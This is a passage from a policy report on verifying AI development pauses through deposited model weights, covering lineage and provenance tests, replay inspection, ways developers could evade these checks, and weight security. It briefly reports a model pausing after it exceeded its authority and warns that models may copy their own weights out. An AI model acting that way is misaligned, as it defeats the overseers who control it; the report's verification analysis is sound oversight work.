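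*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. The program pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using each unit once, and measures how closely the pairing follows the original numbering. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is effectively a random shuffle. Shuffling ten units would leave them all in their original order about once in 3.6 million tries, and a real layer has thousands of units.

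The result is a p-value, the probability of getting a pairing at least this orderly from two models that began with independent random weights. If a custodian accused developers only when the p-value was below one in a million, it would wrongly accuse about one in a million of the developers whose models were unrelated.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 openly available models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B and have publicly documented histories. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the test gave extremely small p-values for all 69. In the published comparisons with Llama 2, the p-values for related models were below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for the computer to store, while those for unrelated models ranged from 0.16 to 0.88.

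The test also works after a great deal of further training. It still detected that Llemma was related to Llama 2 after Llemma had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5 percent of Llama 2's own training. Turning a paused frontier model into a product would probably take a much smaller fraction of its original training. The test would almost certainly catch a developer that simply resumed training and then handed over the result.

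False alarms are a bigger worry when two models have the same developer, data and methods. To check for them, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. They compared the models at four points in training with four weight-based tests. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which would count as a match at the 5 percent threshold common in scientific papers. But chance alone would produce about one such result in 16 tests, and 0.027 is far above one in a million.

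### Disguising a descendant

A developer can defeat the basic test by renumbering the hidden units after training. The model's answers stay the same, but the pairing no longer follows the original order.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. In many current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and the model multiplies their results. Apparently, the model stops working properly if someone renumbers the units without moving both sets together. The second test runs sample text through both models and matches one model's units to the other's twice, first by the responses from one set of weights and then by the responses from the other. If the models are related, the two pairings agree no matter how the developer has renumbered the units.

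This version of the test has no mathematically guaranteed false-alarm rate. But its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be, and its results for every related pair were practically zero. It also works on models of different sizes. Meta used layers of Llama 3.1 8B as the starting point for its smaller Llama 3.2 models, and the test identified which layers Meta had used, so a developer could not hide a descendant just by cutting it down.

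To simulate a more determined attempt to hide a model's origin, Zhu and colleagues replaced the hidden units in one layer of a Llama 2 descendant with a newly trained substitute twice as wide. They repeated this separately for each of the model's 32 layers, and the test detected the relationship every time. But each trial changed only one layer, and a frontier developer would have the resources to replace many at once. Doing so would make the model less capable, which might deter developers more than the test does.

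To make the comparison, a custodian would still need the later model's weights, so the agreement would have to require the developer to provide them. The comparison could run in a neutral cluster like Shavit's that released only the p-value, so nobody would have to read either model's weights. The custodian would also have to reproduce some of the later model's public answers with the submitted weights, to check that the developer had not substituted an unrelated model.

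### Common ancestors and distillation

A match shows that two models share an origin, but not that one came from the other. Zhu and colleagues count two models as related even if a developer trained them separately from a common ancestor. A match between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 would therefore not be very incriminating, because the test would give a match whether OpenAI had reused GPT-6.1's base model, as it said it hoped to, or continued training the finished version.

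To separate these possibilities, the custodian would need the base model too. If *b*, *p* and *n* are the weights of the base, the paused model and the new model, it could calculate

(*n* − *b*) · (*p* − *b*) / |*p* − *b*|².

The dot means multiplying the two lists of changes weight by weight and adding up the results. The answer would be close to 1 if the changes that produced the paused model were still intact in the new one, and close to 0 if the two sets of changes had nothing in common. The changes from two training runs that start from the same base with similar data would probably overlap somewhat, so a value of 0.3 could be hard to interpret. Someone would have to test the measure on models with known histories before a regulator could rely on it.

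Distillation is a more serious gap. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on answers written by an existing one, the teacher. The student starts from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues, who test for shared starting weights, classify it as independent of the teacher. It may still have learned much of what the teacher could do.

Under a copy deposit, a developer could train a new model on the answers of its own copy of the paused model, a method called distillation, and then truthfully report that the new model had passed a lineage test. Whether this broke the developer's promise would depend on the wording of the agreement. An agreement that covers only "further training of the model" would not cover distillation, so it should also say whether distillation is allowed.

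A new model trained from scratch would also give no match, and that result would be correct because the developer had not built on the paused model. Training the new model would still break a promise not to train.

### Comparing answers

If the developer refuses to provide the later model's weights, the custodian can only test that model by sending it questions. The custodian needs to know whether the later model and the deposited one are more alike than unrelated models would be. Tests of whether a service is running exactly the claimed model are unsuitable, because a descendant is supposed to differ from its parent.

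*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that uses other models as controls. The tester sends randomly chosen prompts to the suspected parent, the suspected child and the controls. Suppose the suspected child chooses the same next token as the parent on 640 of 1,000 prompts, and the closest control does so on 550. Chance would typically account for only about two points of that nine-point gap, so the suspicion looks justified.

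If a later model is similar to the deposited one, concluding that it was built from the deposited weights is only justified if the controls are good. Models from the same company may resemble each other because they learned from the same data. The ideal control would be another model the company trained on the same data from a new random start, but outsiders are unlikely to have one.

Alongside their weight tests, Zhu and colleagues measured how far apart models' next-token predictions were, and their results show that similar predictions can be a misleading sign of shared origin. CodeLlama's predictions were further from Llama 2's than those of two models with independent origins, even though Meta made CodeLlama from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues also trained two nearly identical models from different starting weights. At all four points measured, these models' predictions were more similar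 to each other than Llama 2's were to those of any of its four descendants in the published comparison. The measurements come from different models, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But a custodian that relied on similar answers could easily accuse a developer of reusing the deposited weights when it had trained a new model from scratch on its old data.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) also criticises tests based on similar outputs as unreliable, and looks for traces of the training run instead. Language models tend to memorise examples from late in training better than earlier ones, and models derived from them inherit some of this pattern. A model trained from scratch on the same examples in a different random order should not have it. A custodian could use this approach if the deposit included the order of the training data. The test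 can work with the suspect model itself or with only text it generated.

*Stemma* (2026) describes the test that best fits a custodian's position. It requires the original model's scores for possible next tokens, which the deposited weights would provide, but only ordinary text replies from the suspect model. The tester uses the scores to construct probing questions, then checks the replies for signs that the suspect is the original or a model derived from it.

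A developer that had broken a pause would try to evade such tests, and the published versions only partly account for this. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* assumes that whoever altered the model doesn't know the tester's strategy. *Stemma* allows the provider to know the general method but not the particular questions, and assumes that it hasn't adapted the model or its service to evade them. A cheating developer might detect unusual questions and send them to another model. A clear match in the answers would be a good reason to demand the weights, but finding no match would be only weak evidence that the developer had kept to the pause.

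### Approved weights and replay

The custodian can't compare the deposited weights with a model it doesn't know exists. Someone has to monitor the developer's computers to find out whether it is training one. Frozen weights help because inspectors can check whether a monitored computer is running a model they already have.

The most detailed plan to include such a check is Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set it out in July 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an account by a contributor, the two governments would track down existing AI chips, move them to licensed data centres and send auditors to each other's sites. Companies could still run AI in these data centres for business. The proposal includes a list of approved weights and approved software for running them.

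Several technical papers describe how inspectors could enforce such a list:

1. The developer gives the inspectors the approved weights and software, and nobody changes them afterwards.
2. Network taps, the devices that Cankaya and colleagues propose for a data centre's cables, hash its incoming and outgoing traffic.
3. The inspectors pick records at random. As *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains, the developer then has to enter the originals into a separate, secure computer.
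4. That computer replays the chosen inputs through the approved model. If the output differs from the record by more than the agreed tolerance, the developer has to explain why.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists two goals that matter for a pause: enabling inspectors to tell whether a data centre is training models or only running them, and whether it runs only models on the approved list.

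Training would be hard to pass off as ordinary use because it needs far more data. Inspectors with the frozen weights and software can reproduce an answer from the user's input alone, and an input of a million tokens takes up about two megabytes. To reproduce one step in the middle of a training run, inspectors would need the checkpoint from just before it, including the optimizer state. For the illustrative model, that is 14.7 terabytes, or about seven million times as much. Inspectors could therefore limit the size of each input and the computing allowed per answer, and ordinary use would rarely come near the limits.

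To check that a developer is running only permitted models, a custodian needs copies of those models. If OpenAI had deposited only GPT-6.1, inspectors could not have used it to verify that OpenAI's computers were running only GPT-6. They would also have needed GPT-6 and every other model in use, including small ones.

A deposit would ease one difficulty in Plan A. If the inspectors control the computer that replays the records, the developer's secrets could leak, but if the developer controls it, the inspectors can't be sure what it is running. A custodian that already holds the approved weights learns nothing more about them by replaying records on its own machine. It would still see customers' conversations and the developer's software, so the machine would need strict limits on what data could leave it.

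### How many answers to check

Inspectors can't replay everything, but a random sample is surprisingly effective. If a fraction *p* of the recorded outputs comes from another model and the inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of outputs come from another model, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding one, but the chance falls to 26 percent if the share is 0.1 percent. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the number of checks inspectors need is roughly three divided by the share they want to detect.

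| Share of outputs from another model | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 95 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 26 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 3 percent | about 30,000 |

Checking 300 answers is about as informative for a total of a billion answers as for a million. Repeating the checks makes it easier to find rare answers that came from another model. If one answer in 100,000 does, inspectors who check 300 a day have about a two-in-three chance of finding one within a year.

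The calculation assumes that the taps record every output and that each check is reliable. Outputs that leave through an unmonitored cable, or from a building without taps, cannot be sampled. If replay detects another model's output only half the time, the 95 percent in the table falls to 78 percent.

Rejecting genuine outputs would be just as troublesome. If replay wrongly rejects 1 percent of them, 300 checks of an honest developer will produce three false alarms on average, and at least one with 95 percent probability. Inspectors would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Replay would need a far lower error rate, or inspectors would have to run a longer test of the same machine after each mismatch.

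Exact replay would remove most false alarms, but it is harder for a whole company than for one model. The software framework, the mathematical libraries and all custom code must give repeatable results, and an update to any of them can break the match. The AI company Thinking Machines, like DeepSeek, already uses repeatable software for production training, and Thinking Machines reports a slowdown of about 5 percent. A pause would make exact replay easier because the developer could freeze the software along with the weights, though customers would then get improvements more slowly.

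Sampling also weakens the objection that cryptographic proofs are too slow. At the speed Karvonen and colleagues cite for a small model, one machine would take about nine days to produce proofs for 300 sampled tokens. Proofs for a frontier model would take far longer, and each may also have to cover the text before the token. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats such proofs as a fallback to use if they mature.

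### What replay would miss

Even if every recorded output is genuine, the developer may be training a model inside the monitored data centre. The trained weights could stay in the machines' memory until the inspection regime ends or someone carries a storage drive out of the building. Plan A would therefore remove the fast network that connects racks of chips during training. Inspectors could also limit the remaining traffic, perhaps to ten megabytes per second for each rack, which is enough to send ordinary answers. At that speed, sending one full training update for the illustrative model would take 29 hours, even at one byte per weight.

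But training can work without sending full updates. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained with a method that compresses updates 146-fold and sends them only once every 30 steps. At ten megabytes per second, each compressed update for the illustrative model would take about 48 minutes to send. If 30 steps of computing take five minutes, training would be about ten times slower than normal but still possible. However, Covenant-72B used only about 20 groups of machines, and a frontier run would need thousands, so the real slowdown could be much larger.

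Inspectors could also wipe each rack's memory regularly and reload only approved weights, so that a hidden training run would keep losing its progress. In an early test by Amodo Design, a hardware firm developing prototypes for Plan A, a provable wipe apparently took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched, enough to hold six complete checkpoints of the illustrative model.

Much of the other equipment is also at an early stage. Astral Codex Ten says that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, calls for pilots, starting with a demonstration in an existing data centre that only runs models, and for a study of whether manufacturers could make enough taps in time. *Fides*, an open-source test version of a tap, summarises a progress report by Amodo Design that grades 17 pieces of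 necessary engineering and lists only four as active. (The other grades in the summary don't quite add up, so the picture may be slightly better or worse.)

A developer could also divide the work between monitored and hidden computers. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing can go into the model's attempts at tasks, before the developer adjusts any weights. An approved model could make millions of attempts in a monitored data centre, and all of them would pass replay because the approved model produced them. The developer could then use the results to train a different model on a small hidden cluster. Distillation could work in the same way. Inspectors might still notice an unusual volume of machine-written tasks with no customer behind them.

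The hidden cluster need not be large. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects governments to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent unaccounted for. For a company with 500,000 chips, that share would be 7,500. If each chip managed 400 trillion operations per second, and training took six operations per weight for every token, the hidden chips could train the illustrative model on another 10 billion tokens in about six hours. Training a model of that size from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take them a year. A regime that missed 1.5 percent of the chips would therefore not stop the developer from secretly finishing a shelved model during a short pause, though it might prevent the secret training of a new frontier model.

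Even the 1.5 percent is uncertain. In *Plan A*, a list of research that the plan still needs, Larsen (2026) acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects and says that team members had different intuitions about them. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement raised a more basic objection, that researchers may discover a way to produce dangerous AI on modest hardware, which controls on large data centres would miss. Others replied that the plan also tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that most such progress depends on large-scale computing. For a company's pause of a few months, ordinary chips that inspectors fail to find are probably a greater danger than such a discovery.

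Finding an undeclared site takes other methods, such as checking chip sales records and electricity use or talking to willing employees. Once someone finds the site, or the developer releases a model trained there, the deposit becomes useful again for comparison with that model.

| What the developer does | Custodian has the later model's weights | Custodian has only its answers | Replay at monitored sites |
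|---|---|---|---|
| Continues training the paused model | A very strong match, even after long further training | Probably a match, unless the developer disguises the answers | Mismatches if the new version produces recorded outputs |
| Returns to the paused model's base and trains a different version | A strong match; the custodian needs the base to tell this from continued training | Probably a match, with the same ambiguity | Mismatches if the new version produces recorded outputs |
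| Trains a new model from scratch | No match, which is correct | Possibly a misleading resemblance, if the data were the same | Mismatches once the model produces recorded outputs; nothing while it stays in memory |
| Distils the paused model into a new one | No match, although the student learned from the paused model | Possibly a resemblance, but no proof of its cause | The teacher's outputs pass if it is on the approved list; the student's do not |
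| Trains at an undeclared site | Nothing until someone obtains the model; then one of the results above | Nothing until the model is in use | Nothing |

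## How would the weights be protected, and does pooling them make theft worse?

A custodian has to hold model weights to compare a later model with a paused one, or to check that a data centre is running only approved models. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would like to steal those weights, and nobody can undo such a theft. A deposit could make theft more or less likely, depending on how well the custodian guards the weights, how often it takes them out of storage, and whether the developer gives up its own copies.

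### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of protecting weights use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for the report, including government security specialists and security staff at AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, estimates which kinds of attacker could use each one, and defines five security levels by the kinds of attacker each should stop.

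| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions for storing weights | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights where practical; log who uses them | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops; put the keys in a key management system | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Centralise storage on dedicated devices; require several people to approve sensitive access | 2 |
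| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Isolate the storage; use hardware to limit how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Use a completely isolated network; supervise everyone who enters; allow no alternative way to retrieve the keys | 8 |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND presents the scale as a rough guide, not a certification standard. The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

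### Where developers and governments stand in 2026

Developers' published commitments mostly fall in the middle of the scale. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies. Google DeepMind recommended SL2 for models that could significantly help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 for models that had substantially accelerated AI research. It recommended SL4 only for models that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams, and said the whole field would have to adopt that level together. xAI said its security was enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor". Microsoft wrote that security for its most dangerous category of model still needed work, and would probably include physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world.

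Outsiders can rarely tell how much of this is in place. According to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, which SL2 forbids. The speaker expects this to become less common.

METR quotes a California law, Senate Bill 53, that requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. The framework would therefore cover a paused model such as GPT-6.1 Astra. The quoted passage sets no minimum level of security.

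The developers' defences are probably inadequate against a determined state. IFP, a US think tank, wrote in a 2026 report on automated AI research that AI companies cannot currently prevent well-resourced states from stealing their weights, and that no commercial AI data centre is close to SL5. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an earlier report that reached a similar conclusion. That report's evidence included a former OpenAI researcher's account of two weaknesses, one of which staff had raised on internal message channels without getting it fixed. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have fixed both since. Official guidance is also at an early stage. NIST, the US standards agency, published its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* in July 2026 as an initial draft for comment.

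The outlook for a purpose-built facility is better. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 building for running finished models and concludes that proven technology is enough to build one now. It would divide the computers into strictly separate zones connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. The operator would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and little physical access. According to IFP, RAND estimates the cost at $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version.

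IFP wants the US government to build a prototype at SL4 or SL5 to which developers could transfer very sensitive weights "if the situation demands it". This is the closest published proposal to a vault for paused models, although IFP proposes the transfer for security, not to prove that a developer has stopped work. In August 2026, RAND was still recommending detailed design and prototyping, so a custodian that opened this year would probably have to use weaker protection. Los Alamos runs o3 on a classified network, but classified-grade protection is only one item on RAND's SL5 list.

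### Why a stored model is easier to guard

RAND's levels assume customers need the model online at all hours, which limits how far a developer can isolate it. The developer's servers have to hold readable weights, accept requests from outside users and send back answers, while engineers update the software and repair faults. A custodian that only stores a model can encrypt the weights, disconnect the drives and lock the room. Much of the difficulty RAND saw in SL5 came from supporting models in use, so a custodian could reasonably hope to reach a higher security level when storing a paused model than its developer could when serving it.

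The developer could deliver the weights on an encrypted drive and send the key separately. After checking the weights, the custodian would put the drive in a room with no outside network connection and ban phones and laptops from it. Two people from different organisations would have to be present whenever anyone opened the room. The same rule should apply to maintaining the locks, cameras and access logs, since one person could otherwise weaken the system alone.

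Tamper-evident seals would help show whether anyone had opened the container. International nuclear inspectors use seals this way on stored material. A seal doesn't stop a thief, and it is useful only if someone regularly compares it with a record of its original condition, such as photographs of a random pattern in the seal. But it can reveal access that the hash check would miss. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the weights, but copying them leaves the hash unchanged.

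Limits on outgoing data are unusually effective for frontier models because the models are so large. If the custodian's hardware let out one kilobyte per second, enough for more than 150 words of text, the illustrative model's 2.1 terabytes would take 66 years to leave by that route, or 33 years if the thief first reduced each weight to one byte. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits for models in use. Some considered them extremely valuable and easy to tolerate, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work. Disruption hardly matters for a paused model, which has no customers to serve. The doubt about effectiveness remains, because someone could still carry the weights out on a drive.

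Under sole custody, the custodian must also guard against losing the model. If fire or equipment failure has a 1 percent chance of destroying a copy each year, a second copy at an independent site reduces the chance of losing both in the same year to 0.01 percent. But if thieves have a 2 percent chance of stealing readable weights from each site, the second site raises the risk of theft to about 4 percent. The custodian should therefore encrypt the recovery copy and keep its key elsewhere, so that someone who steals the drive cannot read the weights.

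The key then needs a backup too, which conflicts with RAND's SL5 rule against alternative ways to retrieve keys.

### What each evaluation adds to the risk

To test the illustrative model, the custodian would have to load readable weights onto at least 27 GPUs, install software, admit the testers and let the results out. A measure that protects the stored drive may not protect the weights during testing. Confidential computing would help, but it would not reliably stop a state with physical access.

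A paused model can't act while it is on a disconnected drive, but it may also be a risk itself while it is running. Writing about the break-in at Hugging Face, IFP warns that models may soon be able to copy their own weights out of their developers' systems. If a developer paused the model because it exceeded its authority, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1, the testers have a specific reason to keep it off the internet.

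A rough calculation shows how quickly evaluations could use up the advantage of storage. Assume that stored weights have a 0.5 percent risk of theft each year and that each evaluation adds 0.3 percent. With five evaluations, the annual risk is

1 − 0.995 × 0.997⁵ ≈ 2 percent.

With 15 evaluations it is almost 5 percent. These figures are invented, but a custodian that opened the deposit for every interested researcher might protect it no better than the developer had.

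It would make sense to collect requests and run the tests together a few times a year. Testers could prepare and debug their software on a harmless model of the same design, then send in the finished version, so that the real weights are readable as briefly as possible. Replay needs more frequent access. A custodian that checks a data centre's records every day has to keep the approved models available, which makes its security problem more like the developer's. Extra checking equipment can also create new weaknesses, so IFP recommends separating its proposed secure cluster from the one it wants for testing verification technology.

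### Does a deposit make one model easier to steal?

RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the routes to theft, and notes that they can defeat an otherwise comprehensive system. Assume, again for illustration, that thieves have a 5 percent chance each year of stealing a model from its developer and a 2 percent chance of stealing it from the custodian. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one theft succeeds under a copy deposit is

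1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9 percent.

Under true sole custody, only the custodian's 2 percent remains.

| Arrangement | Theft risk in one year | Theft risk over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the only copies | 5 percent | 23 percent |
| Copy deposit | 6.9 percent | 30 percent |
| Sole custody | 2 percent | 10 percent |

The two thefts may not be independent, since both organisations may use the same equipment or face the same intelligence service. For a single model, assuming independence makes little difference. The total risk would stay at the original 5 percent if everyone who could steal the weights from the custodian could also steal them from the developer that year, and it would be 7 percent if the two thefts never happened in the same year.

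The developer's retained copy matters more. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the developer still has a usable copy after a supposed transfer to sole custody, and that it guards this copy as well as it guarded the originals. The average risk would rise from 2 to about 3 percent, and it would be higher if the copy were unguarded on a forgotten drive. Sole custody also leaves the developer's unpublished methods with the developer, and a thief who couldn't reach the custodian's copy might try to steal those methods to rebuild the model. RAND has devised a separate set of security levels for protecting such methods.

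Sole custody reduces the risk of theft only if the custodian is harder to rob than the developer. If their risks were reversed, with 5 percent at the custodian and 2 percent at the developer, depositing a copy would still produce a total risk of 6.9 percent, but sole custody would raise the risk from 2 to 5 percent. A regulator with ordinary office security should refuse a deposit of readable weights.

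The five-year figures probably overstate the harm, because a model becomes less valuable to a thief as it ages. Sytsma (2026) explains in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that reproducing a frontier capability tends to get cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. IFP estimates that Chinese and openly released models are about eight months behind the American frontier. If that gap holds, most of what a thief could gain from a stolen model would be freely available within a year or so. The custodian should therefore have its best defences ready on the first day, and could relax some of them later if an open model caught up. Models with unusual capabilities in areas such as biology might stay dangerous for longer.

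### Five models in one vault

Pooling deposits can reduce the expected number of stolen models, but it also lets a single breach take all of them. Suppose five developers each have one paused model with a 5 percent annual risk of theft, while a shared vault has a 2 percent annual risk of a breach that takes all five. The expected number of models stolen per year is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 if the developers keep the models and 5 × 0.02 = 0.10 if the vault holds the only copies.

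| Arrangement | Expected models stolen per year | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers keep their own models | 0.25 | 23 percent | About 3 in 10 million |
| Copies in one shared vault | 0.35 | 24 percent | 2 percent |
| Sole custody in one shared vault | 0.10 | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| Sole custody in five separate vaults | 0.10 | 10 percent | About 3 in a billion |

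Putting copies in a shared vault is worse on all three measures than leaving the models where they are. Making the vault the only holder of the weights reduces the expected number of thefts by more than half, but it makes losing everything at once tens of thousands of times more likely.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm is added by thefts after the first. If the five models have similar abilities, a criminal group that has stolen one gains relatively little from the other four, so the chance of losing any model matters most. The shared vault does very well by that measure. It does badly if the models are dangerous in different ways, or if losing all five would give a rival state most of a country's lead in AI. The theft of every paused model at once would probably also discredit deposits among a public already worried about frontier AI.

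A vault with five frontier models would attract more determined thieves than one with a single model, so the risk of a break-in might not stay at 2 percent. That risk would have to reach 5 percent before the expected number of stolen models was as high as it would be without a vault, and about 23 percent before the chance of losing at least one model was as high. Shared sole custody therefore has a considerable margin for error, but a shared vault of copies has none.

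Using five separate vaults instead of one would leave the expected number of models stolen unchanged. The chance of losing at least one model would rise from 2 to 10 percent, because thieves would have five places to try. The chance of losing all five would fall to about 3 in a billion, but only if the risks to each vault were independent. If the vaults used the same locks, software or security contractor, and a common flaw had a 1 percent chance of exposing them all in a given year, the chance of losing everything would be at least 1 percent. Using different suppliers would help, though there may not be five good ones.

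Pooling would also cost less. At RAND's price for a proof of concept, five facilities would cost $185–250 million. Vaults that only stored weights would be much cheaper, but skilled guards and security engineers would still be scarce. Five poorly funded vaults, each with a 5 percent risk of theft, would be no safer than leaving the models with their developers.

### The argument over government key escrow

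Cryptographers and governments have argued about storing many secrets in one place since the 1990s. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government decrypt them. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Few customers wanted the chip, and the administration turned to similar schemes for encryption software.

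Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997), in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, objected that escrow adds a route to private data that the user doesn't control. Dishonest employees could abuse it, and collections of keys would be valuable new targets for outsiders. The government also wanted access within hours, at any time of day, without the user's knowledge and across products used all over the world. The paper argued that nobody knew how to secure such a large and complicated system, and that it would be very expensive even if it worked.

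Many of the same researchers returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), after American and British leaders had called for access to encrypted messages and phones. By then, many messaging systems deleted each key soon after using it, so a thief who broke in later could not read old messages. Guaranteed government access would conflict with that practice. Abelson and colleagues also pointed to the theft of millions of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management. Many agencies had relied on that one office, which had poor security.

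Supporters of escrow replied that society already trusts institutions with valuable secrets, and that police would lose an important tool without access. In *The Case for Clipper*, Denning (1995) relied on splitting keys between agencies and on strict legal and auditing procedures. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed a narrower scheme for phones. The manufacturer would guard the unlocking keys much as it already guards the keys it uses to approve software updates. Police would need the phone in their hands, and unlocking it would permanently disable normal use, so the owner would notice. Critics answered that a company uses its update keys rarely and under close supervision, but would have to answer unlocking requests from police every day.

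This last exchange applies to deposited weights. A vault opened three times a year resembles the well-guarded update key, but opening it for every inquiry would make it like the service the critics feared.

Depositing a copy of the weights has the same basic flaw as key escrow, because it adds a second route for theft and leaves the original one open. Sole custody can reduce the risk of theft because it replaces the developer's route with the custodian's. A model deposit also avoids most of the demands that made key escrow so hard to build. A custodian would hold a handful of files instead of keys for millions of people, the developer would know each time the files were opened, and an evaluation could wait for weeks. Even the 1997 paper accepted that companies may need spare keys for their own stored data, and keeping such keys is more like a model deposit than wiretapping is.

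In other respects, weights are more dangerous to collect than escrow keys. Stolen weights give a thief the whole model, provided the thief has the hardware and can supply the code, whereas a stolen escrow key is useless without the message or phone it unlocks. Someone whose key leaks can also change it to protect future messages, but a developer can't change a model that is already on somebody else's computer. The warning about concentrated targets therefore applies fully to weights, and the 2 percent chance of losing all five models is a simple version of it.

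### Dividing the keys

Dividing the keys, as Clipper did, would be a better remedy than using five buildings. The custodian could keep all five models in one vault, encrypt each under its own key, and divide every key among five outside holders, any three of whom could recover it. Thieves who stole all five files from the vault would be unable to read them without the keys.

Assume that each holder has an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of its shares to a thief in a given year. The chance that at least three do is

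10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12 percent.

If the stored files have a 0.5 percent risk of theft, as in the evaluation example, the chance that thieves get both the files and enough shares to read them falls to about 6 in a million. The true figure would be higher, because one government could pressure three holders in its own country, and thieves could collect shares over several years. The holders could replace their shares regularly so that old ones stopped working.

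Divided keys also serve as the backup that sole custody needs. Since the shares are the only way to recover the key, the arrangement arguably satisfies RAND's rule against alternative ways in. But shares can be lost as well as stolen. If each holder has a 5 percent chance of losing its share in a year and nobody replaces lost shares, the chance that three are gone and the model is permanently lost is the same 0.12 percent. A yearly test in which holders prove they still have their shares, without combining them, would catch most losses in time.

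Dividing the keys doesn't protect a model once it is decrypted, and a pooled vault would be opened more often than a vault with one model. Five evaluations a year for each of five models would mean 25 openings. If every opening exposed everything in the vault, the assumed risk of losing all five models would be nearly 8 percent a year instead of 2. The custodian should therefore decrypt one model at a time, on machines that can't reach the other files, and wipe those machines before loading the next model. Each model would still face a risk of about 1.5 percent a year from its own five evaluations, but a thief who broke in during one of them would get only that model.

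## Who should hold the deposit, and who may open it?

Dividing the keys makes it hard for one thief or dishonest employee to read a deposited model. It offers much less protection against people entitled to open the deposit, such as a government or rival developer with lawful access. The agreement should therefore name a custodian with little interest in using the model, and state who may open the deposit and for what purpose.

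### Five possible custodians

With no actual deposits to compare, the table relies mostly on what each kind of organisation already does.

| Custodian | Competence | Independence | Legal exposure | Temptation to use the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Knows which tests matter; may lack a vault and GPUs | Separate from the developer, but part of a government | Trade-secret and constitutional claims from the developer | Low for the regulator, high for other agencies |
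| National laboratory | High | Works for the government that funds it | Government orders, some of them secret | High |
| Private escrow agent | Good at storage and records, poor at running models | Lives on fees, and another company can buy it | Orders from any court or government with power over it | Low |
| International body | Would have to hire experts and build a site | Good on paper, but member states pay for it | May have immunity from national courts; export controls could stop it receiving weights | Low for staff, high for member states |
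| Joint custody by rivals | High if the rivals are AI developers or major powers | Each watches the other | Competition law between companies; export controls between countries | High, but neither can open the deposit alone |

A national laboratory such as Los Alamos, which already runs o3, could guard and test a model better than almost anyone. But a stronger model would speed up the laboratory's own research, which would give it a reason to use the deposited one. A private escrow agent has no such research and has long experience keeping receipts and handling disputes, but it would have to hire someone to run the tests.

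An international body could be harder for any one government to command, since many such bodies have legal immunity, but setting one up would probably take years of negotiation. Rivals could act as custodians sooner and would have the best reason to watch each other. But both might tire of the pause and agree to open their deposits together.

No candidate does well on everything, so it makes sense to divide the work. A private or non-profit agent could store the encrypted files, several other organisations could hold shares of the key, and a laboratory could supply the machines for tests. A regulator could then demand a test without keeping a copy. This is slower and more expensive than giving everything to one government agency, and is worthwhile only if such an agency would be a poor custodian. Two disputes between the US government and Anthropic in 2026 give some evidence that it would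 be.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

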